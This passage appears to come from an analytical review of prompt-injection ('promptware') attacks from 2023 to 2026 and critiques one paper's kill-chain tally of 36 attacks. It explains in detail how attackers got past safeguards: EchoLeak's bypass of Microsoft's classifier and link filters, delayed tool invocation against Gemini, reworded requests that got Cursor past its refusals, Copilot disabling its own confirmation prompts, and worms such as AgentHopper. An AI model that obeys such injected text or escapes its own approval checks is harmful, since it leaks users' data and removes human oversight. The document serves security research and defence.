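### Spread between agents

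Morris II cannot spread until someone writes an email. In October, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) described a faster route through multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. For example, one agent might read web pages, a second might write a report from the first agent's notes, and a third might send the report to a client. If the first agent copies injected text from a web page into its notes, the second agent receives that text in its input and may copy it again.

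The agents exchange messages as part of their normal work, so the attack can spread without a mailbox or a search that happens to retrieve the injected text. Even if the third agent never opens a web page, it can receive instructions from one through another agent in the same system. Its developer may have given it no reason to distrust that agent. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes the result as a local weakness that becomes a failure of the whole system.

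Brodt and colleagues count four stages in Prompt Infection. They record no persistence, because the text passes from agent to agent without needing to be stored. They list only "saturation" as the action on objective, which apparently means the injected text reaches all the agents. If so, they count the spread of the text twice, once as lateral movement and once as the harm.

Research on both kinds of spread still did not fully reflect real products. *AgentWorm* (2026), which presents a later worm, claims that no earlier work had shown a self-copying attack running on its own, from infection to repeated spread, in a production-scale agent system.

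### A channel for new instructions

SpAIware gave the attacker a steady supply of data, but the instruction in ChatGPT's memory was fixed. To change it, the attacker would have to get the victim to visit another malicious page. Rehberger removed this limitation in a demonstration called ChatGPT ZombAI, which he reported to OpenAI in early October 2024 and later presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference.

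Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes the attack, which begins when the victim has ChatGPT open a page on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. Text in one of these issues makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. The instruction tells ChatGPT to open another GitHub issue at the start of every new conversation and follow whatever the attacker has written there. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check that issue once a day, but had it check in every new conversation to make the effect easier to show.

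Rehberger had to work around two of OpenAI's design choices. First, ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so it might not see an attacker's later edits to a page. Rehberger therefore stored a counter in ChatGPT's memory. On each visit, ChatGPT raised the counter by one and opened the GitHub issue with that number, which was always a page it had not opened before. Second, the check on untrusted addresses also restricted which sites ChatGPT could open during an attack. The check allowed GitHub, so Rehberger kept all the instructions there.

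Rehberger used the channel to change the user's name in ChatGPT's memory to Neo and set the user's age to 102. Another instruction made ChatGPT generate a picture based on its memories of the user. These commands were harmless, but they called ChatGPT's tools, and Rehberger could choose each one after the victim had visited the malicious page just once.

Sending data back took a third step. ChatGPT could visit GitHub, but only GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can see the record of those visits. Rehberger needed a site that ChatGPT was allowed to contact, that accepted data in a web address, and whose visitor records he could read. Microsoft's Azure cloud storage met all three conditions. He opened an account and had ChatGPT send the user's information there, which got around the protection that OpenAI had extended to its apps in September.

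This attack outlasted the session, unlike the 2023 remote-control test by Greshake and colleagues, because the instruction to keep fetching was in memory. Brodt and colleagues count five stages in it, without reconnaissance or lateral movement, and treat it as the first promptware with its own C2.

Rehberger recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving a memory, revise its list of approved sites and stop ChatGPT from calling tools automatically once untrusted text is in the context window. He mentions no fix in his post. Asking users before saving a memory would also have addressed SpAIware, since both attacks depended on ChatGPT saving one without the user's approval.

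#### Remote control through ordinary malware

In the same month, Rehberger took control of a computer through Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf. He aimed for remote control because the agent ran on the user's own machine, according to Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*. Brodt and colleagues describe how Claude visited a web page with injected instructions and ran the attacker's code, an ordinary malicious program that then connected to the attacker's server and waited for commands.

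Both demonstrations have "ZombAI" in their names, but they give the attacker different kinds of control. In the attack on ChatGPT, ChatGPT reads and carries out each new instruction, so the attacker can do only what ChatGPT can. In the attack on Claude, once the program is running, the attacker controls the computer directly, and closing Claude would not end that control.

Brodt and colleagues therefore count only three stages in the Claude attack: the web page, the override and the running of code. They exclude its remote-control channel and any foothold the malware keeps on the machine, because conventional malware provides both. This fits their aim of describing what prompts do, but it gives the attack on ChatGPT two more stages than the attack on Claude, even though they rank running code on a victim's machine as the most severe kind of outcome. Limits on memory would not help against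 the Claude attack. The most direct defence they review is to run the agent in an isolated environment, where a malicious program can reach little else.

### Exploring an unknown application

The attackers described so far all knew which application they were attacking. PromptArmor wrote its message for Slack AI, and Rehberger adjusted his text until it worked on ChatGPT. Only one of the thirty-six attacks includes reconnaissance. The three researchers who created Morris II described it in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, published in August 2024.

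Brodt and colleagues summarise the attack as a role-play jailbreak followed by exploration. The injected text gives the language model a general aim and makes it search its own context window for valuable data and available tools, work out what harm is possible, and act on it. The listed outcomes are loss of service for the application's users and changes to database tables. The attack has five stages in the table because it also uses the application's permissions to reach other components.

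The attack in the table began with a direct prompt, so the attacker was already using the application and could have explored it by asking questions. Reconnaissance would be most useful for an indirect injection into an application the attacker has never seen, and that case is a harder test.

Reconnaissance may be rare because researchers who want to publish a flaw in a product pick the product first, so making the model explore would only give it another chance to go wrong. In their review of defences, Brodt and colleagues find none aimed at this stage.

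### A prize for the 482nd attempt

The makers of the AI agent Freysa held a contest in which they put it in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet and invited the public to persuade it to hand over the money. In November 2024, after 481 failed attempts, someone posing as an administrator succeeded and received 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000.

Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware. Freysa is hard to classify because it was a contest, and the winner took real money as a prize. The people who set up the wallet had agreed to the attacks, so this was not hostile use, but it was not a demonstration by researchers either.

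The contest also let attackers keep trying after hundreds of failures, which many real targets would not. The failed attempts did not harm Freysa's makers, who left the wallet open. A bank would presumably block a customer long before the 482nd attempt to talk its software into a transfer. Attackers needed only one success, which is a problem for any defence that works only most of the time.

The attack on Freysa had three stages, as many as the attacks on Bing Chat the year before. Brodt and colleagues describe the escalation as "tool confusion", meaning the winning message misled the model about the use of a tool. Freysa could already transfer the funds, so the winner did not need a stored memory, a second agent or a channel for new instructions.

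## 2025 to January 2026: workplace assistants and coding agents

Freysa could give away money because its makers had let it control a wallet. During 2025, ordinary office assistants and programming tools had comparable powers. Microsoft 365 Copilot answered questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Google's Gemini assistant read calendars, controlled boilers and windows, and opened apps on a phone. Coding agents edited a programmer's files and ran commands, and NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that they did so with the signed-in user's permissions.

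Companies also connected these products to one another. Some coding agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give an agent access to outside services such as a company's ticket system. Text an outsider wrote for one system could then reach an agent working in another.

All seven attacks described here were demonstrations, and their discoverers reported no hostile use. The attacks took very different amounts of work, because an application's normal operation often carries out part of an attack. For example, an inbox stores a malicious email without any effort by the attacker.

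### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a firm's internal data by sending a single email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The email does nothing when it arrives in the employee's mailbox. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps about a project, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive details in its context window and sending them to the attacker in the address of an image, as Bing Chat did in Rehberger's 2023 attack.

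Aim called this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click anything in the email or in Copilot's answer. The attack works only if the employee uses Copilot and the search retrieves the email.

By 2025 Microsoft had several defences against the image method, so Aim's researchers had to find a way past each one.

| Microsoft's defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions | The email was worded as a request to the human recipient, not to Copilot |
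| Copilot removed outside links from its answers | The researchers used a less common Markdown notation for links and images, which the filter missed |
| The browser loaded images only from approved domains | The image address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which then fetched the attacker's address |

The last workaround shows that a list of trusted domains, which had also been part of Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat, offers little protection if a service on the list will fetch any address it receives. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would see at most a broken image, with no sign of where it came from.

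The attacker had to write the email and find the three workarounds. Microsoft's software stored the email, retrieved it, placed an outsider's text beside confidential files and loaded the image. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, and the application supplied much of two of them, persistence and privilege escalation. They count the email's presence in the mailbox as persistence. For privilege escalation, their table lists only "Auto RAG mix", which apparently means that Copilot mixed outside and internal text by itself. As with Slack AI, a stricter definition of escalation would reduce the count to three. Other kill chains divide the attack differently.

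EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the US National Vulnerability Database scores its severity at 7.5, while Microsoft scores it at 9.3. Both records describe an attack over a network that requires no privileges and no user interaction.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and Aim published the attack on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the less common kind of link from outside content. Researchers had demonstrated data theft from Bing Chat and Slack AI before EchoLeak, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data from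 a production AI system.

### Invitation Is All You Need: instructions that wait

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Nassi and Cohen had worked on Morris II, the 2024 email worm, and Nassi is one of the four creators of the promptware kill chain.

Google had designed Gemini to make this kind of attack harder. The user interacts with an orchestrator, a language model that plans each task and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home appliances and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context is private. The calendar agent may read a malicious invitation, but it cannot open a window or start the agent that can. It can only return its output to the orchestrator.

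The researchers got around this design with delayed tool invocation, in which the injected text makes the model wait for a later message before it uses a tool:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent returns the titles, so the instructions enter the orchestrator's context window.
3. Gemini lists the events and does nothing else yet, because the instructions apply only when the user says something like "thanks".
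4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator calls the home agent, which opens a window.

The delay matters because some applications fix their plan before they read outside text, so the text cannot add new actions. Brodt and colleagues explain that a delayed instruction takes effect in a later exchange, when the application makes a new plan with the malicious text already in its context window. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier blog post in which Rehberger used the technique to plant false memories in Gemini.

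The researchers turned on the lights and the boiler by the same route. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. An invitation could make it join a Zoom call and stream video of the user, or open a web page whose owner could estimate the user's location from the phone's internet address. In another test, Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to an outside server.

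The paper lists 14 attack scenarios and rates the risk of each.

| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Offensive messages, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
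| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues write that they demonstrated all 14, but the paper describes the worm and the phishing attack only as things an attacker could do. It relies on Rehberger's post for the disinformation attack. The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Ten of 14 would be 71%, so the figure is probably 11 of 15, with video streaming counted once for each of the two products in the table.

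These ratings are the researchers' own and not CVSS scores. They adapted a cybersecurity standard for cars, which combines the impact of an attack with its likelihood. Impact is the worst result on any of four scales: money, daily life, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. Nearly all the scenarios need only a laptop, degree-level computer skills, the victim's email address, less than a day's preparation and a routine request to Gemini. By the paper's definitions, that gives

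$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

"Very likely" here means that the attack is easy to attempt, since none of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the injected instructions or how often anyone tries such an attack. The paper also estimates that a set of defences would make the attacks "unlikely", but this estimate is based on assumptions about what an attacker would then need, such as expensive equipment and months of preparation, not on a test.

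Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack. The attacker wrote the invitation's title, including the condition that delayed the action. They count Google Calendar's storage of the invitation as persistence, although a user can set the calendar to accept invitations only from known senders. In the fifth stage, lateral movement, the attack used permissions that Gemini already had over other agents and apps.

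The researchers ran the tests on their own accounts and told Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published in August, Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, tightened its treatment of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect injections. It then tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations. Asking for confirmation directly addresses delayed invocation, because a user who has only said "thanks" has an obvious reason to refuse a request to open the window.

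### AgentFlayer: from a support email to a programmer's secrets

The security company Zenity presented a series of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the targets. Of these attacks, Brodt and colleagues include the one on Cursor, an AI code editor. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes that attack.

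The attack begins with an email to a company's support address. Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often connect the support software Zendesk to Jira, where programmers track their work, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. If a programmer has connected Cursor to Jira through MCP and asks Cursor to deal with the ticket, the customer's text enters Cursor's context window.

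In Zenity's first attempt, the ticket asked for API keys, and Cursor refused because handing them over would be bad security practice. The researcher then rewrote the ticket as a request for help with a fault, calling the secret an "apple" and describing the text format of an apple. Cursor searched the project's code and found a login token that matched. The attacker could receive the token through a web address that Cursor opened, or through a comment on the Jira ticket, since some companies automatically copy Jira comments back to Zendesk.

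In a second test, Zenity placed dummy passwords for Amazon's cloud service outside the project folder and switched on Cursor's protection for outside files. Cursor could still read those files. After several refusals, another disguised request led Cursor to find the passwords and prepare to send them to an outside website. Cursor did not send them, because the researcher had switched off auto-run, the mode in which it uses tools without asking.

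Auto-run is therefore an important condition, though Zenity says many programmers switch it on because approving every tool call is exhausting. The model's refusals were a weaker barrier because they depended on how the request was worded. NVIDIA similarly found that Cursor blocked a malicious command in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious software package from a proposed code change.

Willison calls the AgentFlayer attack a case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an application that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. All three capabilities are useful to programmers, and Cursor already had them before the attack. In June 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reported a similar, earlier attack in which the company Cato Networks planted instructions in a support ticket for an agent connected to Jira's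 service desk.

Brodt and colleagues count five stages in AgentFlayer, including persistence in Jira and lateral movement through the "pipeline". The lateral movement is doubtful, because Zendesk and Jira passed the email along as they would any customer's message, before a language model had read it. This looks more like delivery, which is part of initial access. Counting it that way would leave four stages. The attacker used an existing pipeline and ticket store, and only had to write a disguised request.

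Zenity's post reports no CVE number, severity score or fix. Zenity disclosed the attack on 27 June, and Cursor's developers replied three days later that the risk was a known issue. They advised users to connect only to MCP servers that read trusted content, and to list sensitive files that Cursor should ignore. The first piece of advice is hard to follow for a company whose tickets come from customers.

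### A coding agent that could change its own permissions

GitHub Copilot works inside code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code, and its agent mode can edit files and run commands. It normally asks the programmer before running a command. In 2025 Rehberger noticed that it could change files in the project folder without asking, and that one of those files held the setting for whether it had to ask before running commands.

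Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the attack that followed. Rehberger put instructions in a source-code file and asked Copilot about the file. An attacker could also put them in a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of a tool. The instructions first made Copilot edit the settings file to turn off all requests for confirmation. The change took effect immediately, and the instructions then made Copilot run a command on the computer. In the basic demonstration, the command opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. In another, Copilot downloaded malware that connected the computer to a remote server.

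Here "privilege escalation" is close to its usual meaning in computer security, because the agent gained permission to do things that had previously required a person's approval. Brodt and colleagues count four stages: the planted text, the bypass, retrieval-independent persistence and code execution. They do not explain the persistence, but they probably mean that the changed setting stays in the project. If so, the attack persists through a permission rather than through the injected text.

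The attacker mainly had to write the instructions, which could be short. The application provided the editable setting and access to the command line. Rehberger also tried hiding the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was less reliable, and some models refused to follow the hidden instructions.

The flaw, CVE-2025-53773, has a CVSS score of 7.8, or 6.8 after adjusting for factors such as the available fix, according to Berkowitz's website. Both scores are lower than Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, even though an attacker could take over the programmer's whole computer. One reason is that the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, classifies the attack as local and requiring user action.

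Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher also reported it. Microsoft said it was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022, a related Microsoft editor, as affected in versions from 17.14.0 until 17.14.12. In the official record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the status of exploitation as "none" on 13 August.

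The fix may not have been complete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November 2025 social media post in which a researcher claims to have bypassed it, leading Microsoft to release another fix under CVE-2025-64660. Rehberger had warned Microsoft that other files in the project folder could also be used to run code, including one that defines automatic tasks. He thought it would be better to have a person approve every file change. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also considered user attention critical. According to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to his test attacks on Copilot's chat in VS Code, but could still trick it reliably.

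### AgentHopper: infection through shared code

Rehberger found ways to run code through several other coding agents that summer, and wondered whether one injected text could exploit them all. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes the resulting virus, which works on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro.

The injected text contains separate instructions for each product, and the agent follows those meant for it. Copilot, Amp and Kiro could change their own configuration in ways that let them run the attacker's code. Amazon Q allowed a file-search command that can also start other programs. In each case, the agent downloads and runs AgentHopper, an ordinary program.

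This program searches the computer for Git repositories, the folders in which programmers keep shared code and its history. It adds the injected text to the top of a file and uploads the change to GitHub. When another programmer downloads that code and works on it with a vulnerable agent, the infection starts again on the second computer.

The language model only has to start the program, which copies the injected text without errors, whereas in Morris II the model had to copy the text itself. The attacker must write the program as well as the injected text, but Rehberger found the program worryingly easy to write with an AI coding tool. Git and GitHub provide the storage and the route to other programmers.

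Brodt and colleagues count five stages in AgentHopper, including persistence in the repository and lateral movement through Git. Their rule is to leave out what ordinary malware does. AgentHopper is a mixed case under this rule, because malware does the copying but leaves a prompt in each repository. They list the attack's action on objective as "exponential spread", which appears to count the spreading a second time, as with Prompt Infection. Rehberger did not measure exponential growth. His program asked for his approval before infecting each repository, so that it could not escape the test.

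Their table dates AgentHopper to December 2025, but Rehberger published his post about it that August, as the last in his series the Month of AI Bugs. The later date probably comes from his December presentation at the 39C3 hacker conference, which heise online's *39C3* reports. The makers of all four agents had fixed the flaws by the time of the August post. Rehberger advised programmers to put a passphrase on the keys that authorise uploads and to use GitHub's branch protection, which restricts direct changes to important code. These measures could stop the program from spreading even after an agent had run it.

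### ZombieAgent: memory and a mailing list

On 8 January 2026, the security company Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, a group of attacks on ChatGPT. They build on Radware's earlier ShadowLeak attack, in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send private data to an outside web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might find no trace of the transfer in its own records.

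OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so it could open an address only exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplies a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in sequence. The attacker's server records which addresses ChatGPT visited.

To make the attack persist, the attacker needs the user to share a malicious file with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first is that whenever the user writes something, ChatGPT should read a particular email from the attacker and follow it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after it had used a connected service, such as Gmail, in the same conversation. It had not blocked ChatGPT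 from using memory first, so ChatGPT could load the rules and then open the email.

The spreading attack starts with an email instead of a file. The malicious email stays in Gmail until the user asks ChatGPT to do something there. It then makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which emails the same text to each address. Brodt and colleagues call this "self-replication", but the attacker has to run a server to send the copies, whereas the assistant in the Morris II tests copied the text itself.

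Brodt and colleagues count five stages by combining the attack that stores instructions in ChatGPT's memory with the one that spreads by email. Radware presents these as separate types of attack with different entry points. The spreading attack alone might still have five stages under Brodt and colleagues' rules, since its email persists in the inbox. They record no command-and-control (C2) stage, although the memory attack comes close to having one. ChatGPT rereads the attacker's email every time the user sends a message, so a second email with the same subject could perhaps deliver new instructions. Radware does not describe trying this.

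Radware reported the flaws to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware's post gives no severity score. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says thefts had already taken place, but its summary is AI-generated and Radware reported no victims.

### Reprompt: new instructions during a session

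Varonis' *Reprompt*, also published in January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim clicks a link to the genuine Copilot website. The link contains a prompt written by the attacker, which Copilot runs as the victim's first message as soon as the page opens. This is a direct injection under Damianakis and Psounis' definition, even though the user is the victim.

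eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* explains the next two steps. Copilot's protections against leaking data seemed strongest on the first attempt, so the attacker's prompt told it to perform each action twice. Copilot then kept requesting further instructions from the attacker's server, which allowed the theft to continue. According to The Hacker News (2026), this went on even after the victim had closed the chat.

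Brodt and colleagues count five stages in Reprompt, including command and control (C2) and persistence within the session. Reprompt gives the attacker control only while the session lasts, unlike its 2024 forerunner, ChatGPT ZombAI. The attacker builds the link and the server behind it, and relies on Copilot for the automatic first prompt, the active session and the ability to fetch web pages.

Microsoft fixed the flaw after Varonis reported it. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. In June 2026 Varonis said it had found a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot Enterprise Search, which can read any company information its user can.

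## February 2026: thirty-six attacks counted by stage

Reprompt is one of thirty-six attacks that Brodt and colleagues collected, dating from February 2023 to January 2026. Four of them, including Reprompt, are from January 2026. They published the collection on 10 February 2026 in the second version of their paper, and Schneier's website lists no later version. The thirty-six attacks are the main evidence for the claim that prompt injection has developed from manipulating a single input into a multistep attack resembling malware.

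### Choosing and coding the attacks

Brodt and colleagues describe the thirty-six attacks as prominent studies and real-world incidents affecting production systems. They do not say where they searched, what made an attack prominent or which candidates they rejected, and these choices affect what readers can conclude about attacks in general. The collection lists three attacks for 2023, its first year. It leaves out a case discussed in the paper's first version, in which someone persuaded a car dealership's chatbot in late 2023 to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar.

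Each row of the main table lists one attack's date, target and type of application, followed by a cell for each of the seven stages. Each of these cells contains a short label, such as "RAG-dep" for retrieval-dependent persistence, or a dash.

An appendix fully explains the coding of only two attacks, ChatGPT ZombAI (Rehberger's remote-control demonstration) and the calendar attack on Gemini. For most of the others, the paper gives only the labels and a few remarks. It reports no independent coders. In studies that sort material by hand, two people often code it separately and report how often they agreed, which helps readers judge how much the categories depend on one person's opinion. Brodt and colleagues also write that they have nothing to share beyond the paper because they developed no code, so outsiders have no coding manual to apply to the same attacks.

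The team assigned codes to some of its own work. Nassi helped create three of the nine attacks with five stages: the email worm Morris II, the 2024 attack that explores an unknown application, and the calendar attack on Gemini. A second coder from outside the team would have been useful here, although this overlap doesn't make the codes wrong.

### The distribution

The table below shows how many attacks had each stage count. The last column is an average calculated from those numbers.

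| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Six or seven | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3.95 |
| **All** | **36** | **3** | **11** | **13** | **9** | **0** | **3.78** |

For the last period, the calculation is

$$\frac{(1 \times 2) + (5 \times 3) + (9 \times 4) + (6 \times 5)}{21} = \frac{83}{21} \approx 3.95$$

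The mean number of stages rose by 1.29 in all. Of that rise, 1.08 came between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 mean is based on only three attacks. Between 2024 and the last period, the mean rose by just 0.20. The share of attacks with at least four stages grew more noticeably over the same time, from seven of twelve to fifteen of twenty-one.

Morris II, from March 2024, has five stages, and no later attack in the collection has more. Short attacks continued to appear, such as the two-stage HashJack in November 2025. In HashJack, the attacker puts instructions after the hash sign in a web address, and an AI browser that reads the address can then mislead its user or leak data.

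Brodt and colleagues describe a shift from three stages in 2023 to four in the later periods. Four was the most common number in 2025–26, as they say, but in 2024 three-stage and four-stage attacks were equally common, with four of each.

### Which stages account for the growth

Counting by stage instead of by attack gives the same total of 136, and shows which stages became more common.

| Stage | 2023 (3 attacks) | 2024 (12) | 2025–26 (21) | All (36) |
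|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Action on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| **Total** | **8** | **45** | **83** | **136** |

Every attack has initial access and an action, so those two stages cannot contribute to any growth in the number of stages per attack. Privilege escalation is absent only from the three attacks with two stages, so every attack with three or more stages has all three of these. Attacks with four or five stages add one or two of the other four.

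Persistence rose from none of the 2023 attacks to 57% of those in 2025–26, and lateral movement rose from none to 38%. Together they account for 0.95 of the 1.29-stage increase in the mean, or about three-quarters. Privilege escalation accounts for most of the rest, but only because one of the three attacks in 2023, the hidden text in an image for GPT-4V, did not need to overcome a restriction. If that attack had needed to, privilege escalation would have become slightly less common over time.

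After 2024, persistence and lateral movement together added 0.29 to the mean number of stages per attack. Reconnaissance and command and control (C2) appeared in a smaller share of attacks, which offset some of that increase.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard components of promptware campaigns. This is reasonable for persistence, which appears in just over half of the recent attacks, but most of them still lack lateral movement. Only five of the twenty-one recent attacks have both, as does Morris II from 2024.

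Lateral movement also covers very different events. In three of the eight recent cases, an attack could spread to other people through shared code, software with a hidden backdoor or copies of an email. In the other five, it moved between applications, tools or company systems that were already connected. For example, one attack made the coding agent Devin expose a service on its machine to the internet. The table lists Devin's use of its permissions as lateral movement and the exposed service as the action on objective. The growth in lateral movement therefore does not mean that worms have become common. The collection includes three worms, two of which have five stages.

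Both trends are consistent with a change in targets. Brodt and colleagues note that early attacks mostly targeted chatbots, while later ones targeted assistants built into phones and programming tools that can run code. Attacks on these newer targets may have more stages even if they take the attacker no more work.

### Numbers that do not match

The paper gives three different totals for attacks with at least four stages. Brodt and colleagues write "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and at least fifteen in the introduction, but their table shows twenty-two. Both lower figures are technically true because of the phrase "at least". They may have confused the figures for 2025–26 with those for the whole collection, since that period had twenty-one attacks, fifteen of which had four or more stages. The distribution supports twenty-two, with seven attacks from 2024 and fifteen from 2025–26.

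The analysis also lists six of the twelve attacks in 2024 as having persistence, while the main table lists five. The totals support the table, because the stages for 2024 add up to 45 in the published distribution and would add up to 46 if six attacks had persistence. The number of five-stage attacks in 2024 also differs between passages, and the table supports three.

Brodt and colleagues report six five-stage attacks in the last period, then refer to Reprompt as one additional incident, though it is already among the six. They also list it under enterprise software, but it targeted the consumer version of Copilot.

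None of these errors would reverse the trend, but they suggest that the prose and the tables come from different drafts, so the main table is the better source where the two disagree.

### The January version

The first version of the paper, by Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, appeared on 14 January 2026. Its model had five of the current seven stages; reconnaissance and C2 were missing. Its table listed seven attacks, all presented as examples of the complete chain.

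The first version's table was meant to show that real attacks could fit the model. Every attack in it was complete, so it could not show whether attacks had grown longer. The second version, 27 days later, added two stages, twenty-nine attacks and another author, Feldman. The comparison between periods first appeared in this version, along with the seven-stage model, because this was the first version to include short attacks.

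The model had five stages in the January version and has seven in the February version, so an attack with five stages is now missing two. By the February codes, only six of the thirty-six attacks have all five original stages.

In January, Brodt and colleagues also called promptware "a distinct class of malware". In February they changed this to a new class of malware execution mechanism, and changed the title to match. The later wording fits attacks in which the injected text only starts an ordinary malicious program.

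Three of the original seven attacks have substantially different codes in the second version.

| Attack | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic ProbLLMs | Instruction override, retrieval-independent persistence, movement through permissions | Control bypass, no persistence, movement through permissions |
| ZombieAgent | Entry by email, instruction override, retrieval-dependent persistence, movement through permissions | Entry by email or file, control bypass, retrieval-independent persistence, self-replication |
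| IdentityMesh | A ticket sent to Slack, movement through a pipeline, phishing | A GitHub issue read by Perplexity's Comet browser, movement across applications, theft of Gmail messages and phishing |

Agentic ProbLLMs is the entry for an attack on Claude Computer Use that Rehberger presented at a conference in December 2025. Its count fell from five stages to four between the two versions. The correction removed the persistence stage, because anything conventional malware does on the victim's computer does not count.

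The December entry also appears to repeat an attack already in the table, Rehberger's October 2024 attack on Claude Computer Use. In both entries, Claude visited a malicious web page and ran the attacker's code. If they are the same attack, Brodt and colleagues counted it twice and coded it differently each time, with three stages in 2024 and four in 2025, when they added lateral movement. Removing the second entry would leave the mean for 2025–26 at 3.95. But the repetition would be an unusually clear example of how much the coding can vary, since one attack would have been coded as having three, four and five stages across two versions.

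ZombieAgent still counts as five stages in February, but for different reasons. The January codes describe an email that ChatGPT retrieves from the inbox, while the February codes combine Radware's memory attack with its attack that spreads.

Nearly the whole IdentityMesh row changed, including the product under attack. Both versions of the row refer to the same research by the security company Lasso, which covered more than one attack. In January, Brodt and colleagues put the Slack attack in the table and mentioned the Comet attack in the text. The five stages stayed the same, although the row now describes a different attack.

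The entry for SpAIware, the attack that planted false memories in ChatGPT, also changed. In January, it described the outcome as a chatbot under remote control. The second version lists ChatGPT ZombAI separately and assigns C2 to that attack instead. This is an improvement, because SpAIware's stored instruction could not be changed remotely.

### Does a stored email count as persistence?

Nine of the seventeen attacks with persistence have only the retrieval-dependent kind, in which the injected text stays in a mailbox or similar store until the application fetches it.

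But attackers often have to use such a store to deliver the text at all. To reach an assistant that reads email, an attacker sends an email, and the mailbox keeps it. That single email then counts as initial access when the assistant reads it and as persistence because it stays in the mailbox. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which divides attacks into components instead of stages, treats delivery and persistence as separate properties, so delivery through a mailbox would not be enough to establish persistence.

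Leaving out all retrieval-dependent persistence changes the results as follows.

| | Mean, 2024 | Mean, 2025–26 | Attacks with at least four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.75 | 3.95 | 22 |
| Without retrieval-dependent persistence | 3.50 | 3.67 | 17 |

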